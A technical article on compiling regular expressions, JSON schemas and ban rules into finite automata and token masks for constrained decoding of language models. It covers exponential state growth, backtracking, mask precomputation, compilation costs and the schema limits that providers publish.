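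Construction also takes little computation. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* uses the method to find every vocabulary token that fits at each point in a list of permitted values, and reports that building time is proportional to the total length of the tokens. With at most one live state per character, a list of 10,000 banned phrases of 20 characters each needs at most 200,000 live states.

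For a list of permitted values, the DFA is even simpler, because every value starts at the first character and the machine never has to fall back. The same paper counts 1,380 tree nodes for 100 synthetic tool names and 42,460 for 10,000. Nodes grow more slowly than names because many names share prefixes. The paper also describes the tree as the minimal DFA, but this is only true when no endings can merge. The tree for its example list of `medical_billing`, `medical_coding` and `medical_records` has 29 nodes. After `medical_bill` and after `medical_cod`, the only legal ending is `ing`, so minimization merges those two nodes and the ones that follow them. It also merges the three final nodes, which leaves 24 live states and doesn't change the token masks.

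An anchored pattern, usually written with a leading `^`, can match only at the start of the text. For `^x.{k}y`, the machine has only one attempt to track and can stop checking once it fails. Network security tools have used such patterns for decades, and much of what is known about DFA growth in practice comes from them. In *Fast and Memory-Efficient Regular Expression Matching for Deep Packet Inspection*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2006) examined the rules of Snort, a program that scans network traffic for signs of attack. They found that 53.8% of its patterns contained a fixed length restriction and that about 80% of those began with an anchor, which prevented exponential growth.

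An anchor only helps if it also fixes where the counting starts. Yu and colleagues give the example `^B+[^\n]{3}D`, which means one or more `B`s at the start, then three characters other than a line break, then `D`. A `B` can also be one of the three characters. After `BBB`, the gap may have begun after the first, second or third `B`, so it may hold two, one or no characters so far. The possible counts always form an unbroken range between 0 and 3, and there are ten such ranges. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Regular Expression Matching for Deep Packet Inspection*, draw the DFA for the same pattern with different letters, and it uses ten states to distinguish them. For a gap of *j* characters the number of ranges is (*j* + 1)(*j* + 2)/2, so growth is quadratic. With *j* = 1,024, a length that occurs in Snort's rules, there are more than half a million ranges. In `^.*x.{k}y`,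 the `.*` lets the match begin anywhere, so the DFA is as large as it would be without the anchor.

The DFA for a JSON object with keys in a fixed order also stays small. It has to track the output's position in the list of keys, and its size is roughly the sum of the sizes of the parts for the individual keys and values. Optional keys add little to the size, because the last key written determines which keys may still follow.

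### Gaps with a maximum or minimum length

A variant of the running example forbids `x`, then at most *k* characters, then `y`. When *k* = 2, for example, `xy`, `xay` and `xaby` are all illegal. One natural NFA uses the chain from the exact rule, with transitions added so that a `y` leads to the broken state from each of the states 1 to *k* + 1. The rest of the NFA works as before, so the subset construction again produces $2^{k+1}$ live sets.

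But the filter can drop the older attempts, because a `y` that comes close enough to any `x` also comes close enough to the latest one, which has the fewest characters after it. The filter therefore needs to store only how many characters have followed the latest `x`. The stored value is either a number from 0 to *k* or "more than *k*, or no `x` yet", which gives *k* + 2 live states. No two of them can merge. Suppose *i* characters have followed the latest `x` in one text, where *i* is at most *k*, and another text has either more than *i* characters after its latest `x` or no `x` at all. Appending *k* − *i* copies of `a` and then a `y` to both texts breaks the rule only in the first.

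For *k* = 2, minimization merges the eight live sets into four states:

- {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2}, {0, 1, 3} and {0, 1, 2, 3}, where the last character was an `x`;
- {0, 2} and {0, 2, 3}, where one character has followed the latest `x`;
- {0, 3}, where two have;
- {0}, where no `x` is near enough to matter.

At *k* = 19, the final DFA has 21 live states, but a compiler that starts from this NFA has to build 1,048,576 sets before it can merge them.

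A different NFA for the same rule avoids the problem. The compiler can expand the gap into *k* optional characters in a row, such as `x.?.?y` for *k* = 2. Right after an `x`, this NFA is in every position of the gap at once, because any of the optional characters may be missing. Each further character removes the position nearest the `x`. The positions left from an older `x` are therefore always among those left from the latest `x`, so the construction produces only *k* + 2 live sets.

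Some engines remove redundant alternatives while they build the automaton. Moseley, Nishio and colleagues (2023), in *Derivative Based Nonbacktracking Real-World Regex Matching with Backtracking Semantics*, describe one that shipped with Microsoft's .NET 7. Each state is an expression for what may still follow, and the engine drops an alternative if a quick test shows that another covers it, as `.?y` covers `y`. They found this critical for acceptable speed on patterns with long runs of optional parts. The test misses some redundant alternatives by design, since deciding in general whether two expressions are equivalent is PSPACE-hard.

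If the rule forbids a gap of at least *k* characters, only the earliest `x` matters, because every `y` is illegal once *k* characters have followed that `x`. The minimal DFA again has *k* + 2 live states: one for texts with no `x`, one for each count from 0 to *k* − 1 of characters after the earliest `x`, and one for counts of *k* or more. The chain NFA for this rule has a loop on its last state before the `y`. The subset construction still produces $2^{k+1}$ live sets, because that last state may be active or inactive alongside any combination of the *k* states before it. Yu and colleagues group minimum gaps with exact ones and give about $2^j$ states for a gap of length *j*. For a minimum gap, this is an upper bound, and the minimal DFA is far smaller.

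A Snort rule discussed in both papers shows how much the number of states can depend on what the filter has to report. The pattern `AUTH\s[^\n]{100}` matches `AUTH`, a white-space character and then 100 characters without a line break, which may be an attempt to overflow a mail server's memory. Xu and colleagues put its DFA at over 10¹³ states. A scanner needs about that many if it must flag every position where a match ends, because each `AUTH` starts its own count and any combination of counts can be running. A ban filter only has to catch the first match. The earliest attempt always finishes first, because nothing has to follow the hundredth character, and a line break ends every running attempt except one whose `AUTH` it directly follows. By tracking one attempt at a time, Yu and colleagues reduced the DFA to 106 states.

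But the regular expression they print for the reduced version would be unsafe as a filter. It consumes an `A` and the next character together whenever that character isn't `U`, so on `AAUTH` it consumes both `A`s and misses the `AUTH` that starts at the second. The fallback step in Aho and Corasick's method avoids this mistake.

### Exact gaps and requirements in any order

With an exact gap, the automaton must track each attempt separately, and the proof in the previous section shows that none of the $2^{k+1}$ live states can merge. The proof relies on the gap being allowed to contain an `x`. The rule `x[^x]{k}y` forbids this, so every new `x` ends the previous attempt, and *k* + 2 live states are enough.

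The opening character and the gap can be more complex than `x` and a dot. Moseley and colleagues compared regular-expression engines by searching the collected works of Mark Twain for 15 patterns, including `[a-q][^u-z]{13}x`. The letters from `a` to `q` can both start a match and occur in the gap, so a DFA that bans this pattern has $2^{14}$ = 16,384 live states. Without this pattern, Rust's engine would have clearly won the comparison.

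Format rules also cause exponential growth when they require several items in any order. Suppose the output must contain each of *m* different letters at least once. The DFA's state must record which of these letters have already appeared, so the DFA needs one state for each of the $2^m$ subsets.

An NFA can guess, but it still needs at least $2^m$ states for this rule. For each set *S* of the required letters, let $u_S$ be a text that lists the letters in *S*, and let $v_S$ list the other required letters. Every text $u_Sv_S$ is legal. If the accepting paths for two different sets *S* and *T* were in the same state after $u_S$ and $u_T$, the NFA could switch between them, as in the previous section's proof about allowed texts, and accept both $u_Sv_T$ and $u_Tv_S$. But some letter belongs to only one of the two sets, say *S*. That letter is in neither $u_T$ nor $v_S$, so the NFA would accept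 a text that is missing a required letter. With the letters `p` and `q`, for example, the texts `pq` and `qp` are both legal, but switching between their paths gives `pp` and `qq`. The $2^m$ sets therefore require $2^m$ different states. Computer scientists call the collection of pairs $(u_S, v_S)$ a fooling set.

If a rule instead bans texts that contain all *m* letters, the DFA still needs $2^m$ states, but an NFA for the allowed texts needs only *m* + 1. The NFA guesses at the start which letter will be missing and then checks only that that letter is absent.

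The argument also holds for words if something, such as a space, separates them. *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* (2026) describes each required phrase *c* as the language $\Sigma^*c\,\Sigma^*$, meaning anything, then *c*, then anything, and a list of required phrases as the intersection of these languages. One of the earlier decoding methods it builds on keeps a separate list of candidate outputs for every state of the minimal DFA, so the number of lists roughly doubles with each phrase. This is manageable for short lists of phrases. CommonGen, a benchmark that asks a model to write a sentence containing three to five given concepts, has 8 to 32 subsets of concepts per sentence, while a list of 20 required phrases has more than a million subsets.

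JSON objects raise the same difficulty because the order of their keys has no meaning. Bruyère, Pérez and Staquet (2022), in *Validating Streaming JSON Documents with Learned VPAs*, show that an automaton for an object with *n* keys needs at least $2^n$ states if the keys may come in any order, whereas with a fixed order the number is proportional to *n*. The fooling-set argument applies because each key-value pair acts as a required letter, and after any part of the object the filter's state must record which keys are still to come. Ten keys therefore need at least 1,024 states, and 20 need at least 1,048,576. Writing a separate branch for every order would be even worse, since ten keys have 3,628,800 orders. Bruyère and colleagues avoid the growth in their validator by building the automaton for one fixed order and checking other orders with a separate graph of the keys. If a schema permits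 arbitrary extra keys but no repeated ones, no finite automaton can enforce it, because it would have to store every key name used so far.

Even with a fixed key order, some schemas cause exponential growth. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) includes a schema for function calls in which the JSON keyword `anyOf` requires at least one of several pairs of keys. As the number of pairs increases, the NFA grows linearly and the minimal DFA exponentially. In a simple case, the optional keys $a_1$ to $a_n$ come first, followed by the optional keys $b_1$ to $b_n$, and the schema requires some $a_i$ together with the matching $b_i$. After the $a$ keys, the DFA's state must record exactly which of them are present, because a later $b_i$ completes a pair only if $a_i$ is there. The DFA therefore needs a different state for each of the $2^n$ subsets. An NFA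 can nondeterministically choose one pair and track only that pair.

### Bounded repetition

The format rule `[a-z]{0,5000}` permits up to 5,000 lower-case letters. Its minimal DFA has 5,001 live states, one for each possible number of letters so far. An NFA needs at least as many, because it passes through 5,001 states while accepting 5,000 letters. If any two of these were the same, it could repeat the loop between them and accept a text that is too long. The growth therefore comes from the notation, not from making the automaton deterministic.

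The number of states is linear in the bound but exponential in the length of the written rule, because each additional digit multiplies the bound by about ten. Nested bounds also multiply. The expression `((a{1000}){1000}){1000}` is 23 characters long and permits only a run of one billion `a`s. Any automaton for it has at least a billion and one states. Ahead-of-time compilation would have to build all of them, even though no model would ever finish that output.

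Moseley and colleagues call large counters "an Achilles heel" of all the leading engines that avoid backtracking. They report that other popular engines of this type expand counters into copies before building the NFA, which makes it larger from the start. Large counter bounds are common in practice. In the network rules that Yu and colleagues studied, the length restrictions on character classes averaged 233 and reached 1,024.

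When a ban rule uses a bound to require an exact gap, the two kinds of growth combine. The NFA for `x.{5000}y` has 5,003 states, and the minimal DFA has $2^{5001}$ live states.

### Many rules in one automaton

Most filters contain more than one rule. A single DFA for all of them needs only one lookup per character, but it must track the text's progress through every rule, so its number of states can be as large as the product of the separate DFAs' state counts. For example, combining two DFAs with 1,000 states each may produce one with a million. The same bound applies when a developer combines a format rule with a ban rule.

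Rules with an open-ended gap cause exponential growth, whereas lists of fixed words don't, because Aho and Corasick's method builds an automaton that grows only with the sum of the words' lengths. The pattern `AB.*CD` forbids `CD` anywhere after `AB`, and its DFA has only four live states. This DFA must track whether the text already contains `AB`. With a second rule, `EF.*GH`, the joint DFA must also track whether the text contains `EF`. It needs separate states for all four combinations, because whether appending `CD` breaks a rule depends on `AB`, and whether appending `GH` does depends on `EF`. With *r* rules of this shape and different words, there are at least $2^r$ combinations. Yu and colleagues extend the count to rules with *w* open-ended gaps each, which need $(w+1)^r$ states. One pattern for remote-desktop traffic, `rdpdr.*cliprdr.*rdpsnd`, has two such gaps. Ten rules like it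 would produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, even though each rule's own DFA is small.

*Fast Practical Compression of Deterministic Finite Automata* (2023) lists DFA sizes for sets of real rules from Snort and from Suricata, another program that scans for attacks. The third column of the table below is the number of rules multiplied by their average length.

| Source of rules | Rules | Total length, in characters | DFA states |
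|---|---|---|---|
| Snort | 12 | about 410 | 991 |
| Snort | 50 | about 1,500 | 15,902 |
| Snort | 175 | about 6,600 | 1,069,239 |
| Suricata | 32 | about 3,800 | 13,577 |
| Suricata | 194 | about 19,200 | 995,152 |

From the smallest Snort rule set to the largest, the total length of the rules grows 16-fold and the number of states grows more than 1,000-fold. None of the 32 rules in the Suricata set has a length restriction, but 91% use wildcards, so length restrictions can't explain the size of that set's automaton.

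A table like this can include only sets whose DFA somebody managed to build. Xu and colleagues tried to compile 57 patterns, half the rules in L7-filter, a Linux tool that identifies which application is using a network. Their program had not finished after creating more than 50 million states and using more than 50 gigabytes of memory. That is about a kilobyte per state, the size of 256 four-byte transitions.

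The number of rules alone is a poor predictor of the DFA's size. *Deterministic vs. Non Deterministic Finite Automata in Automata Processing* (2022) added patterns to a single automaton one after another. The minimal DFA grew exponentially compared with the NFA for what the paper calls mesh benchmarks, while for a synthetic benchmark the two had the same number of states throughout.

### Backtracking fails on different patterns

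Many regular-expression libraries use backtracking instead of building a DFA. They try one way of matching the text and, if it fails, go back to the last choice and try another. Backtracking can also take exponential time, so people easily confuse this problem with exponential growth in the size of a DFA.

The usual example is `(a+)+b`, which a vLLM security advisory also cites. The inner `a+` matches a run of `a`s, and the outer `+` allows several runs in succession. A text of *n* `a`s can be divided into runs in $2^{n-1}$ ways, since each of the *n* − 1 places between two letters may or may not be a boundary. `aaa`, for instance, can be one run of three, a run of two and a single letter in either order, or three single letters. If no `b` follows, a simple backtracking matcher tries all of these divisions, and those of every shorter run at the start of the text as well. It therefore looks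 for the `b`

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{n-1} = 2^n - 1$$

times. With 30 `a`s, that is more than a billion failed checks.

All these divisions describe the same text, so a DFA has no reason to tell them apart. The expression means one or more `a`s followed by a `b`, exactly like `a+b`. An NFA for it needs only three states, 0 for the start, 1 after an `a` and 2 after the `b`. From state 1, another `a` may continue the current run or begin a new one, but both possibilities lead back to state 1. The subset construction gives:

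| Set | Next on `a` | Next on `b` |
|---|---|---|
| {0} | {1} | dead |
| {1} | {1} | {2} |
| {2} | dead | dead |

The sets {0}, {1} and {2} are live. No two of them can merge, because only {2} accepts immediately, and a `b` is legal from {1} but not from {0}. The minimal DFA therefore has three live states and a dead one, and it checks 30 `a`s in 30 steps. As a ban rule, `(a+)+b` forbids every text that contains `ab`. Its DFA is simpler still, because it only has to track whether the last character of a legal text was an `a`.

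The deterministic automaton for `x.{99}y` has $2^{100}$ live states, but a backtracking matcher handles the pattern quickly. When it finds an `x`, it skips 99 characters and checks whether the next one is a `y`. It has no choices to revisit, so each `x` takes about 100 steps, and a text of 10,000 `x`s takes about a million. A checker that looks for nested repetition, the usual warning sign for slow backtracking, would therefore reject `(a+)+b`, which compiles to four states, and accept `x.{99}y`, which no computer could compile in full.

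## Computing every token mask ahead of time

A compiled filter needs a DFA over bytes and a list of the tokens that each state allows. In *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, Willard and Louf (2023) showed how to compute these lists before generation starts, and they implemented the method in Outlines, an open-source Python library. They compared it with Microsoft's Guidance library, which at the time tested all 50,257 tokens of GPT-2's vocabulary at every step and matched the pattern from the start of the output each time. Guidance's steps therefore slowed as the output grew, while Outlines only looked up the current state in a table.

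### An index from states to tokens

For each token, the method starts from every DFA state that can read the token's first character, because a token may occur anywhere in the pattern. It then follows the token's characters through the DFA from each of these states. If every character has a transition, the method adds the token to the starting state's list. Otherwise, it rejects that starting state for the token.

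Willard and Louf use the example pattern `([0-9]*)?\.?[0-9]*` for decimal numbers, with a vocabulary of five tokens, `A`, `.`, `42`, `.2` and `1`. No state can read `A`, so it is on no list. The lists for states before the decimal point contain the other four tokens, and those for states after it contain only `42` and `1`. During generation, the engine looks up the current state's list in a hash table, and the average lookup time doesn't depend on the vocabulary size or the text length.

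The output must also remain a viable prefix, so a state's list should contain only the tokens that lead to a live state. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) defines the list this way. Willard and Louf's walk produces the same list if the compiler first deletes every dead state. Deleting a dead state also removes the transitions into it, so any walk that would enter it fails.

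For a DFA with $|Q|$ states and a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, each at most $\ell$ characters long, building the index takes at most about $|Q| \cdot |V| \cdot \ell$ transitions. With 1,000 states, 128,000 tokens and four characters per token, that is 512 million transitions, or about half a second at one nanosecond each. An engine can reduce the number of transitions by walking the token trie once from each state, but with either method the time is proportional to the number of states.

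Willard and Louf call the computation needed to build the index "effectively irrelevant" because it happens outside the sampling loop. Their index for a slightly extended Python grammar took only about 50 MB, even though they had not minimized its DFAs. They expected memory use to be low on average, partly because a typical pattern rejects many of the vocabulary's tokens. That reason doesn't apply to ban rules, which accept nearly every token in nearly every state.

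### Tokens as transitions

Koo and colleagues obtain the same lists for regular expressions in a different way, using a transducer, which is a finite automaton that writes output as it reads input. Their transducer reads tokens and writes each token's characters. It has one central state, and each token has a loop that starts and ends there. The loop for `foo` writes `f`, then `o`, then reads the token `foo` while writing the last `o`. Loops that begin with the same characters can share transitions, so the transducer looks like the token trie with the end of every token joined back to the root.

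The compiler then composes the two machines by feeding the transducer's output into the pattern's automaton. Each state of the combined machine pairs a state of the automaton with a position inside a token. For `(foo)+d`, the loop for `food` takes the automaton from state 0 to state 4 and returns the transducer to its centre. The only input on this path is the token `food`, so the compiler can shorten the path to a single transition from 0 to 4.

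On five test patterns with the vocabulary of Google's Gemma models, this method compiled between 6,850 and 13,400 times faster than version 0.0.34 of Outlines. For a JSON object, compilation took a few milliseconds instead of tens of seconds. Koo and colleagues credit most of the gain to OpenFST, an existing library with optimized operations on transducers. Outlines was therefore slow on these small patterns mainly because of its implementation, which is not what causes the exponential growth in the number of states.

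The largest speed-up, for quoted text, also relied on a shortcut for wildcards. A state that accepts almost any character has almost as many outgoing transitions as the vocabulary has tokens. Koo and colleagues replace these transitions with a single one that has a precomputed mask, such as "every token without a line break". This works when all the tokens in the mask lead to the same state. Under the `x`…`y` rule, they can lead to different states, because the next state depends on where each token contains an `x`.

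Koo and colleagues make the combined machine deterministic as a last step, which in general can take exponential time. Cognetta and Okazaki (2025), in *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction*, prove that this step is unnecessary if the pattern's automaton is already a minimal DFA. From any state of the pattern, the characters of a given token lead to only one state, so once the compiler has shortened the paths, no state has two transitions for the same token. The token-level automaton has no more states than the DFA, and a compiler can build it in polynomial time, so all the exponential growth comes from making the pattern itself deterministic.

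### Canonical tokenization

A tokenizer normally splits a text in one way, called its canonical tokenization. In Cognetta and Okazaki's example, it splits `racecar` into `race` and `car`. A mask that checks only characters also lets the model write the same text as `r`, `a`, `ce`, `car`. The model computes its next probabilities from the tokens, and its training data contained few noncanonical sequences like this one.

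Cognetta and Okazaki construct transducers that permit only the canonical split. They cover MaxMatch, which always takes the longest token that fits, and byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters and merges neighbouring pieces in a fixed order of priority. For BPE, they represent each merge as a transducer with three states. They prove that the size of the resulting machine stays polynomial if the compiler minimizes it after every merge. Multiplying the state counts gives a bound of only $3^m$ times as many states as the pattern for *m* merges, which would be too many to build for the tens of thousands of merges in a real tokenizer.

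Applying all the merges to a test pattern still took 229 seconds with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Intersecting the pattern with a prebuilt automaton that accepts every canonical token sequence took 0.45 seconds. That automaton has 6,400 states, but its 173 million transitions occupy 4.5 GB. Cognetta and Okazaki reduced this to 450 MB by storing only the forbidden pairs of tokens, which is enough because the permitted next tokens in a canonical BPE sequence depend only on the last token.

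Every ban rule contains $\Sigma^*$, which matches any text, and Cognetta and Okazaki warn that the automaton for such a pattern can become very large. The benefit to users of enforcing canonical tokenization is also uncertain. Cognetta and Okazaki cite two proofs that it brings the output distribution closer to the one the model learned from, but also studies in which other tokenizations carried useful information. In *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, the model Qwen3-8B chose names from lists of 500 to 5,000 tools, 100 times for each of four list sizes, and produced the same tokens whether or not the filter enforced canonical tokenization.

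### Memory for the exact-gap rule

For *k* = 20, the DFA for the `x`…`y` rule has $2^{21}$ = 2,097,152 live states. At 1 KB per state, the byte transitions take about 2 GB, which an ordinary laptop can hold.

The masks take more memory, about 34 GB for all the states. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and one bit per token, each mask occupies 16,000 bytes. A full token-level table would also record which state each token leads to. At four bytes per token, that adds 512,000 bytes per state, or more than a terabyte in total. An engine can avoid storing these next states by running the chosen token's bytes through the byte transitions.

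It can also store identical masks only once. A `y` as the first byte of a token is illegal if the oldest of the last 21 characters is an `x`, a `y` as the second byte is illegal if the second-oldest is an `x`, and so on. If no token has a `y` after its tenth byte, the mask depends only on the ten oldest characters, so there are at most 1,024 different masks, which together take about 16 MB. The DFA still needs all 2,097,152 states, because the newer characters will affect later masks.

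For *k* = 40, there are $2^{41}$ = 2,199,023,255,552 live states. There are still at most 1,024 different masks under the same assumption, but the byte transitions alone would take about 2.25 million gigabytes.

### Long lists of permitted values

Compiling every mask works very well for lists of permitted values, such as the names of the tools an AI agent may call. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, from August 2026, computes the token list for every node in the tree of values in a single pass.

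The program first builds an Aho–Corasick automaton whose search patterns are the vocabulary's tokens. It then walks the tree of values and feeds each character to this automaton, which outputs every token that ends at the current node. A token of four characters started four nodes higher up, so the program adds it to that node's list. At a fork, the program saves the automaton's state and restores it before taking the next branch.

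With the values `medical_billing`, `medical_coding` and `medical_records`, the automaton matches the token `medical` after seven characters, and the program adds it to the root's list. Further down, the automaton matches `_bill` on one branch and `_cod` on another. Both tokens start at the node after `medical`, so the program adds them to that node's list.

Testing every token at every node could take up to $N \cdot |V| \cdot \ell$ steps, where $N$ is the total number of characters in the values. The single pass takes about $(N + |V|) \cdot \ell$. Most of this work goes into the token automaton, so compilation time barely rises as the list grows. The comparison below is with XGrammar 0.1.11, an open-source engine that vLLM can use, on the 151,000-token vocabulary of Qwen3-8B.

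| Values in the list | Compilation, trie | Compilation, XGrammar | One mask, trie | One mask, XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 ms | 3 ms | 0.65 µs | 9.5 µs |
| 100 | 31 ms | 15 ms | 0.65 µs | 5.4 µs |
| 1,000 | 33 ms | 75 ms | 0.65 µs | 5.8 µs |
| 10,000 | 40 ms | 239 ms | 0.65 µs | 5.9 µs |

XGrammar compiles short lists faster than the trie does, and the two take equal time at about 300 values. With 100,000 values, the trie takes 67 milliseconds and XGrammar takes 2.7 seconds. The crossover depends on the vocabulary. With 1,000 values, the trie compiled 6.4 times as fast as XGrammar for a 32,000-token vocabulary, but only 1.2 times as fast for a 262,000-token vocabulary.

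The paper's most striking result is that, with 1,000 tool names and 256 simultaneous requests, vLLM completed 219 requests per second with the trie and 7.5 with XGrammar, a 29-fold difference. Faster mask computation explains very little of this. With 128 simultaneous requests, where the difference was 22-fold, XGrammar spent 0.78 milliseconds per step on masks while the GPU took about 10 milliseconds to run the model, so eliminating the mask time would raise throughput by about 8%.

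Nearly all of the gain comes from how each filter connects to vLLM. Stored masks can use a simple hook that runs alongside the model, while XGrammar's masks go through a separate pipeline that compiles a grammar for each request and adds scheduling delays. According to the paper, the 29-fold figure is specific to vLLM. The trie also handled more requests per second than unfiltered generation, which reached 104, because filtered answers averaged 3.2 tokens instead of 8.7.

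A controlled test in the paper separates the effect of storing masks from the effect of how they are computed. For 1,000 values, both automata had 6,786 states. Once the program had also stored XGrammar's mask for every state, a lookup took 0.08 microseconds with either automaton. But computing the masks took 6.5 seconds with XGrammar and 33 milliseconds with the trie method, because XGrammar created a new matcher for every state. A program written specifically for DFAs could close some of this gap.

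The single pass works only because the list is finite and forms a tree. Exactly one path leads to each node, so the program can find where a token began by counting back. A DFA with loops or merged branches, such as one for a ban rule, can have several paths into the same state, and the token may have begun in a different state on each. Finite lists also have short masks, which ban rules do not. With 1,000 tool names, the root allows 72 of the 151,000 tokens, and nodes two characters down allow three on average. The program can store the allowed tokens as short lists of numbers, which take 0.9 MB for 10,000 values and 8 MB for 100,000.

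A valid value can also be wrong. In the paper's test on the official US list of 74,719 diagnosis codes, the filter guaranteed that every answer was on the list, but none was correct. With 42 to 150 categories, a filtered method had the best accuracy in 21 of 24 combinations of model and dataset.

### Compilation times for real JSON schemas

JSON schemas are more varied than lists of values. For *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected 9,558 schemas, mostly from real software, and timed several engines on the same hardware. The table shows the median compilation time in seconds. Outlines converts each schema into a regular expression and compiles it in advance. Guidance, which has since been redesigned, and llama.cpp compute their constraints during generation. XGrammar does part of the work in advance. It had to run with different model software, and two of its medians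 are missing from the table.

| Schemas | Guidance | llama.cpp | XGrammar | Outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls (GlaiveAI) | under 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 3.48 |
| GitHub, easy | under 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 3.71 |
| GitHub, medium | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 8.05 |
| Snowplow | under 0.01 | 0.05 | – | 3.91 |
| Kubernetes | 0.01 | 0.05 | – | 5.29 |

These medians exclude schemas that any engine in the comparison failed to process. In a separate test of how many schemas each engine could handle, Geng and colleagues allowed 40 seconds for compilation and another 40 for generation, and counted anything slower as a failure. Outlines often took between 40 seconds and 10 minutes on schemas with arrays, limits on the number of items (a form of bounded repetition), or lists of permitted values.

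Outlines was still slow after its long compilation, taking 30 to 47 milliseconds per token, compared with 15 to 17 for the same model without a filter. Koo and colleagues had measured only tens of microseconds per step for the mask operations in Outlines, so most of the delay probably arose elsewhere in the software. Guidance took 6 to 9 milliseconds, less than the unfiltered model, because it inserts tokens directly wherever the schema leaves no choice. Several of the researchers behind the benchmark work at Microsoft, which develops Guidance, but small choices in the set-up cannot explain such large differences in compilation time.

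### When compilation pays for itself

Suppose *n* requests use the same filter and each produces *T* tokens. Compiling in advance saves processor time overall if

$$C_{\text{pre}} - C_{\text{lazy}} < n \, T \, (m_{\text{lazy}} - m_{\text{pre}}),$$

where $C$ is the compilation time and $m$ the time per mask, with and without precomputed masks. For 1,000 tool names, the trie takes 33 milliseconds to compile and 0.65 microseconds per mask, while LLGuidance takes 3 milliseconds and 85 microseconds. The trie breaks even after about 356 tokens. At 3.2 tokens per answer, that is about 110 answers from the same list.

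A server can lower this threshold by building the Aho–Corasick automaton for the vocabulary once and reusing it for all lists, since it depends only on the tokenizer. Each new list then typically takes less than 5 milliseconds, and the trie makes up for this time after at most 24 tokens, or about eight answers.

A fixed safety filter is the best case for compiling in advance, because the operator can compile it once, before the service opens. If one ban rule applies to a million requests, 8 seconds of compilation averages 8 microseconds per request. For the exact-gap rule with *k* = 20, each full walk over Qwen's token trie takes two and a half milliseconds, so computing the masks for all 2,097,152 states would take one processor core about an hour and a half. Over a million requests, that averages about 5 milliseconds each.

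When a user sends a new schema with a request, the compiled result may never be reused. The user also waits for compilation before seeing the first token, unless the server can compile the schema while the model reads the prompt, as XGrammar does. In Geng and colleagues' test on function calls, XGrammar took 0.12 seconds to compile and Guidance took 0.01, but XGrammar produced its first token slightly sooner, after 0.30 seconds rather than 0.36. Outlines needed 8 seconds to compile a typical medium-sized schema, so even if it compiled while the model read the prompt, a user whose prompt took a fraction of a second to read would still wait more than 7 seconds.

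Storing compiled schemas helps only if the same schemas are used again. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI agents often have a different set of tools for each request. With 30 optional tools there are more than a billion possible sets, so a cache of complete grammars will rarely contain the right one. The XGrammar-2 engine recognises identical parts of different grammars and reuses the masks for those parts. While the model processes the prompt, the engine computes a fixed number of the masks that take longest to compute, and it computes the others when generation reaches them. Li and colleagues report that it compiles grammars more than six times as fast as earlier engines.

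Reusing parts in this way suits format rules, because each tool's schema occupies its own section of the automaton. A ban rule, however, applies throughout the text. If an engine merges a ban rule and each user's schema into a single DFA, the result is new for every request, so the engine must compile it each time instead of reusing it across requests.

A filter takes up the same amount of memory however many requests a server handles. Each server with its own copy of the *k* = 20 filter needs 2 GB for the byte transitions. Models with different vocabularies can share those transitions, but each vocabulary needs its own masks.

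## Compilation limits and denial of service in deployed systems

A customer who calls a commercial language model can attach a JSON schema to the request, and the provider's server compiles it into a filter while the customer waits. No fast method predicts the size of a filter for arbitrary patterns, so providers limit the schema, the size of the compiled filter or the compilation time.

### What providers reject

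On Google's Vertex AI service, a schema that is too complex can cause error 400, which means the server won't accept the request. Google Cloud's *Structured output* lists the likely causes as long property names, high limits on array length, enums (lists of permitted values) with many entries, and objects with many optional properties, alone or in combination, but gives no numbers. The *Known Limitations* of ai-sdk-provider-gemini-cli, a community-built connector for Gemini models, quotes the error message: the schema "produces a constraint that has too many states for serving."

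Under the limits in Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, one request may contain at most 20 tools with strict schemas, 24 optional parameters and 16 parameters with a union type, such as "string or null". The last two limits apply to the total across all strict schemas in the request, so four strict tools with six optional parameters apiece reach the limit of 24. A request within all three limits can still exceed an unpublished limit on the size of the compiled grammar, and compilation times out after 180 seconds. The server keeps a compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use. Changing the schema's structure or the set of tools forces a new compilation, but changing only a name or description field does not.

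OpenAI's *Structured outputs* allows much larger schemas, with up to 5,000 properties, 10 levels of nesting and 1,000 enum values. Property names, definition names and fixed values may total up to 120,000 characters, and the values in a single enum with more than 250 text values may total up to 15,000 characters. A forum thread, *Measuring Maximum Depth and Object Properties in Structured Outputs*, quotes earlier limits of 100 properties and five levels. Databricks' *Structured outputs* allows at most 64 keys.

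Providers also differ in what they do with a constraint they can't enforce. Anthropic rejects the request with an error. Google Cloud ignores unsupported fields and answers anyway, and Databricks doesn't enforce limits on the length of text or the size of objects and arrays. Developers using those two services have to check such constraints after generation.

### Linear growth against a fixed budget

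Most of the listed causes do not make a DFA grow exponentially. The table shows how the smallest DFA grows when the keys come in a fixed order.

| Schema feature | Growth in the number of states |
|---|---|
| Property names and enum values | at most the total number of characters |
| Minimum or maximum for an integer | a few states per digit |
| Maximum array length | the limit times the states for one item |
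| Array inside an array | the product of both limits times the states for one inner item |
| Optional properties | at most quadratic |
| Union type for a single value | the sum of the alternatives |
| Union that links several keys | exponential in some cases |

The length limits of nested arrays multiply because the automaton must track the number of finished outer items while it checks the next one. In an example from ai-sdk-provider-gemini-cli, a product has up to 10 variants with up to 10 images each, so the automaton needs about 100 copies of the part that checks an image. With both limits at 100, it would need 10,000. This explains why Google Cloud advises customers to flatten nested arrays. Anthropic avoids counting by not supporting maximum array lengths and by allowing only 0 or 1 as a minimum, so the automaton only has to track whether the array is empty.

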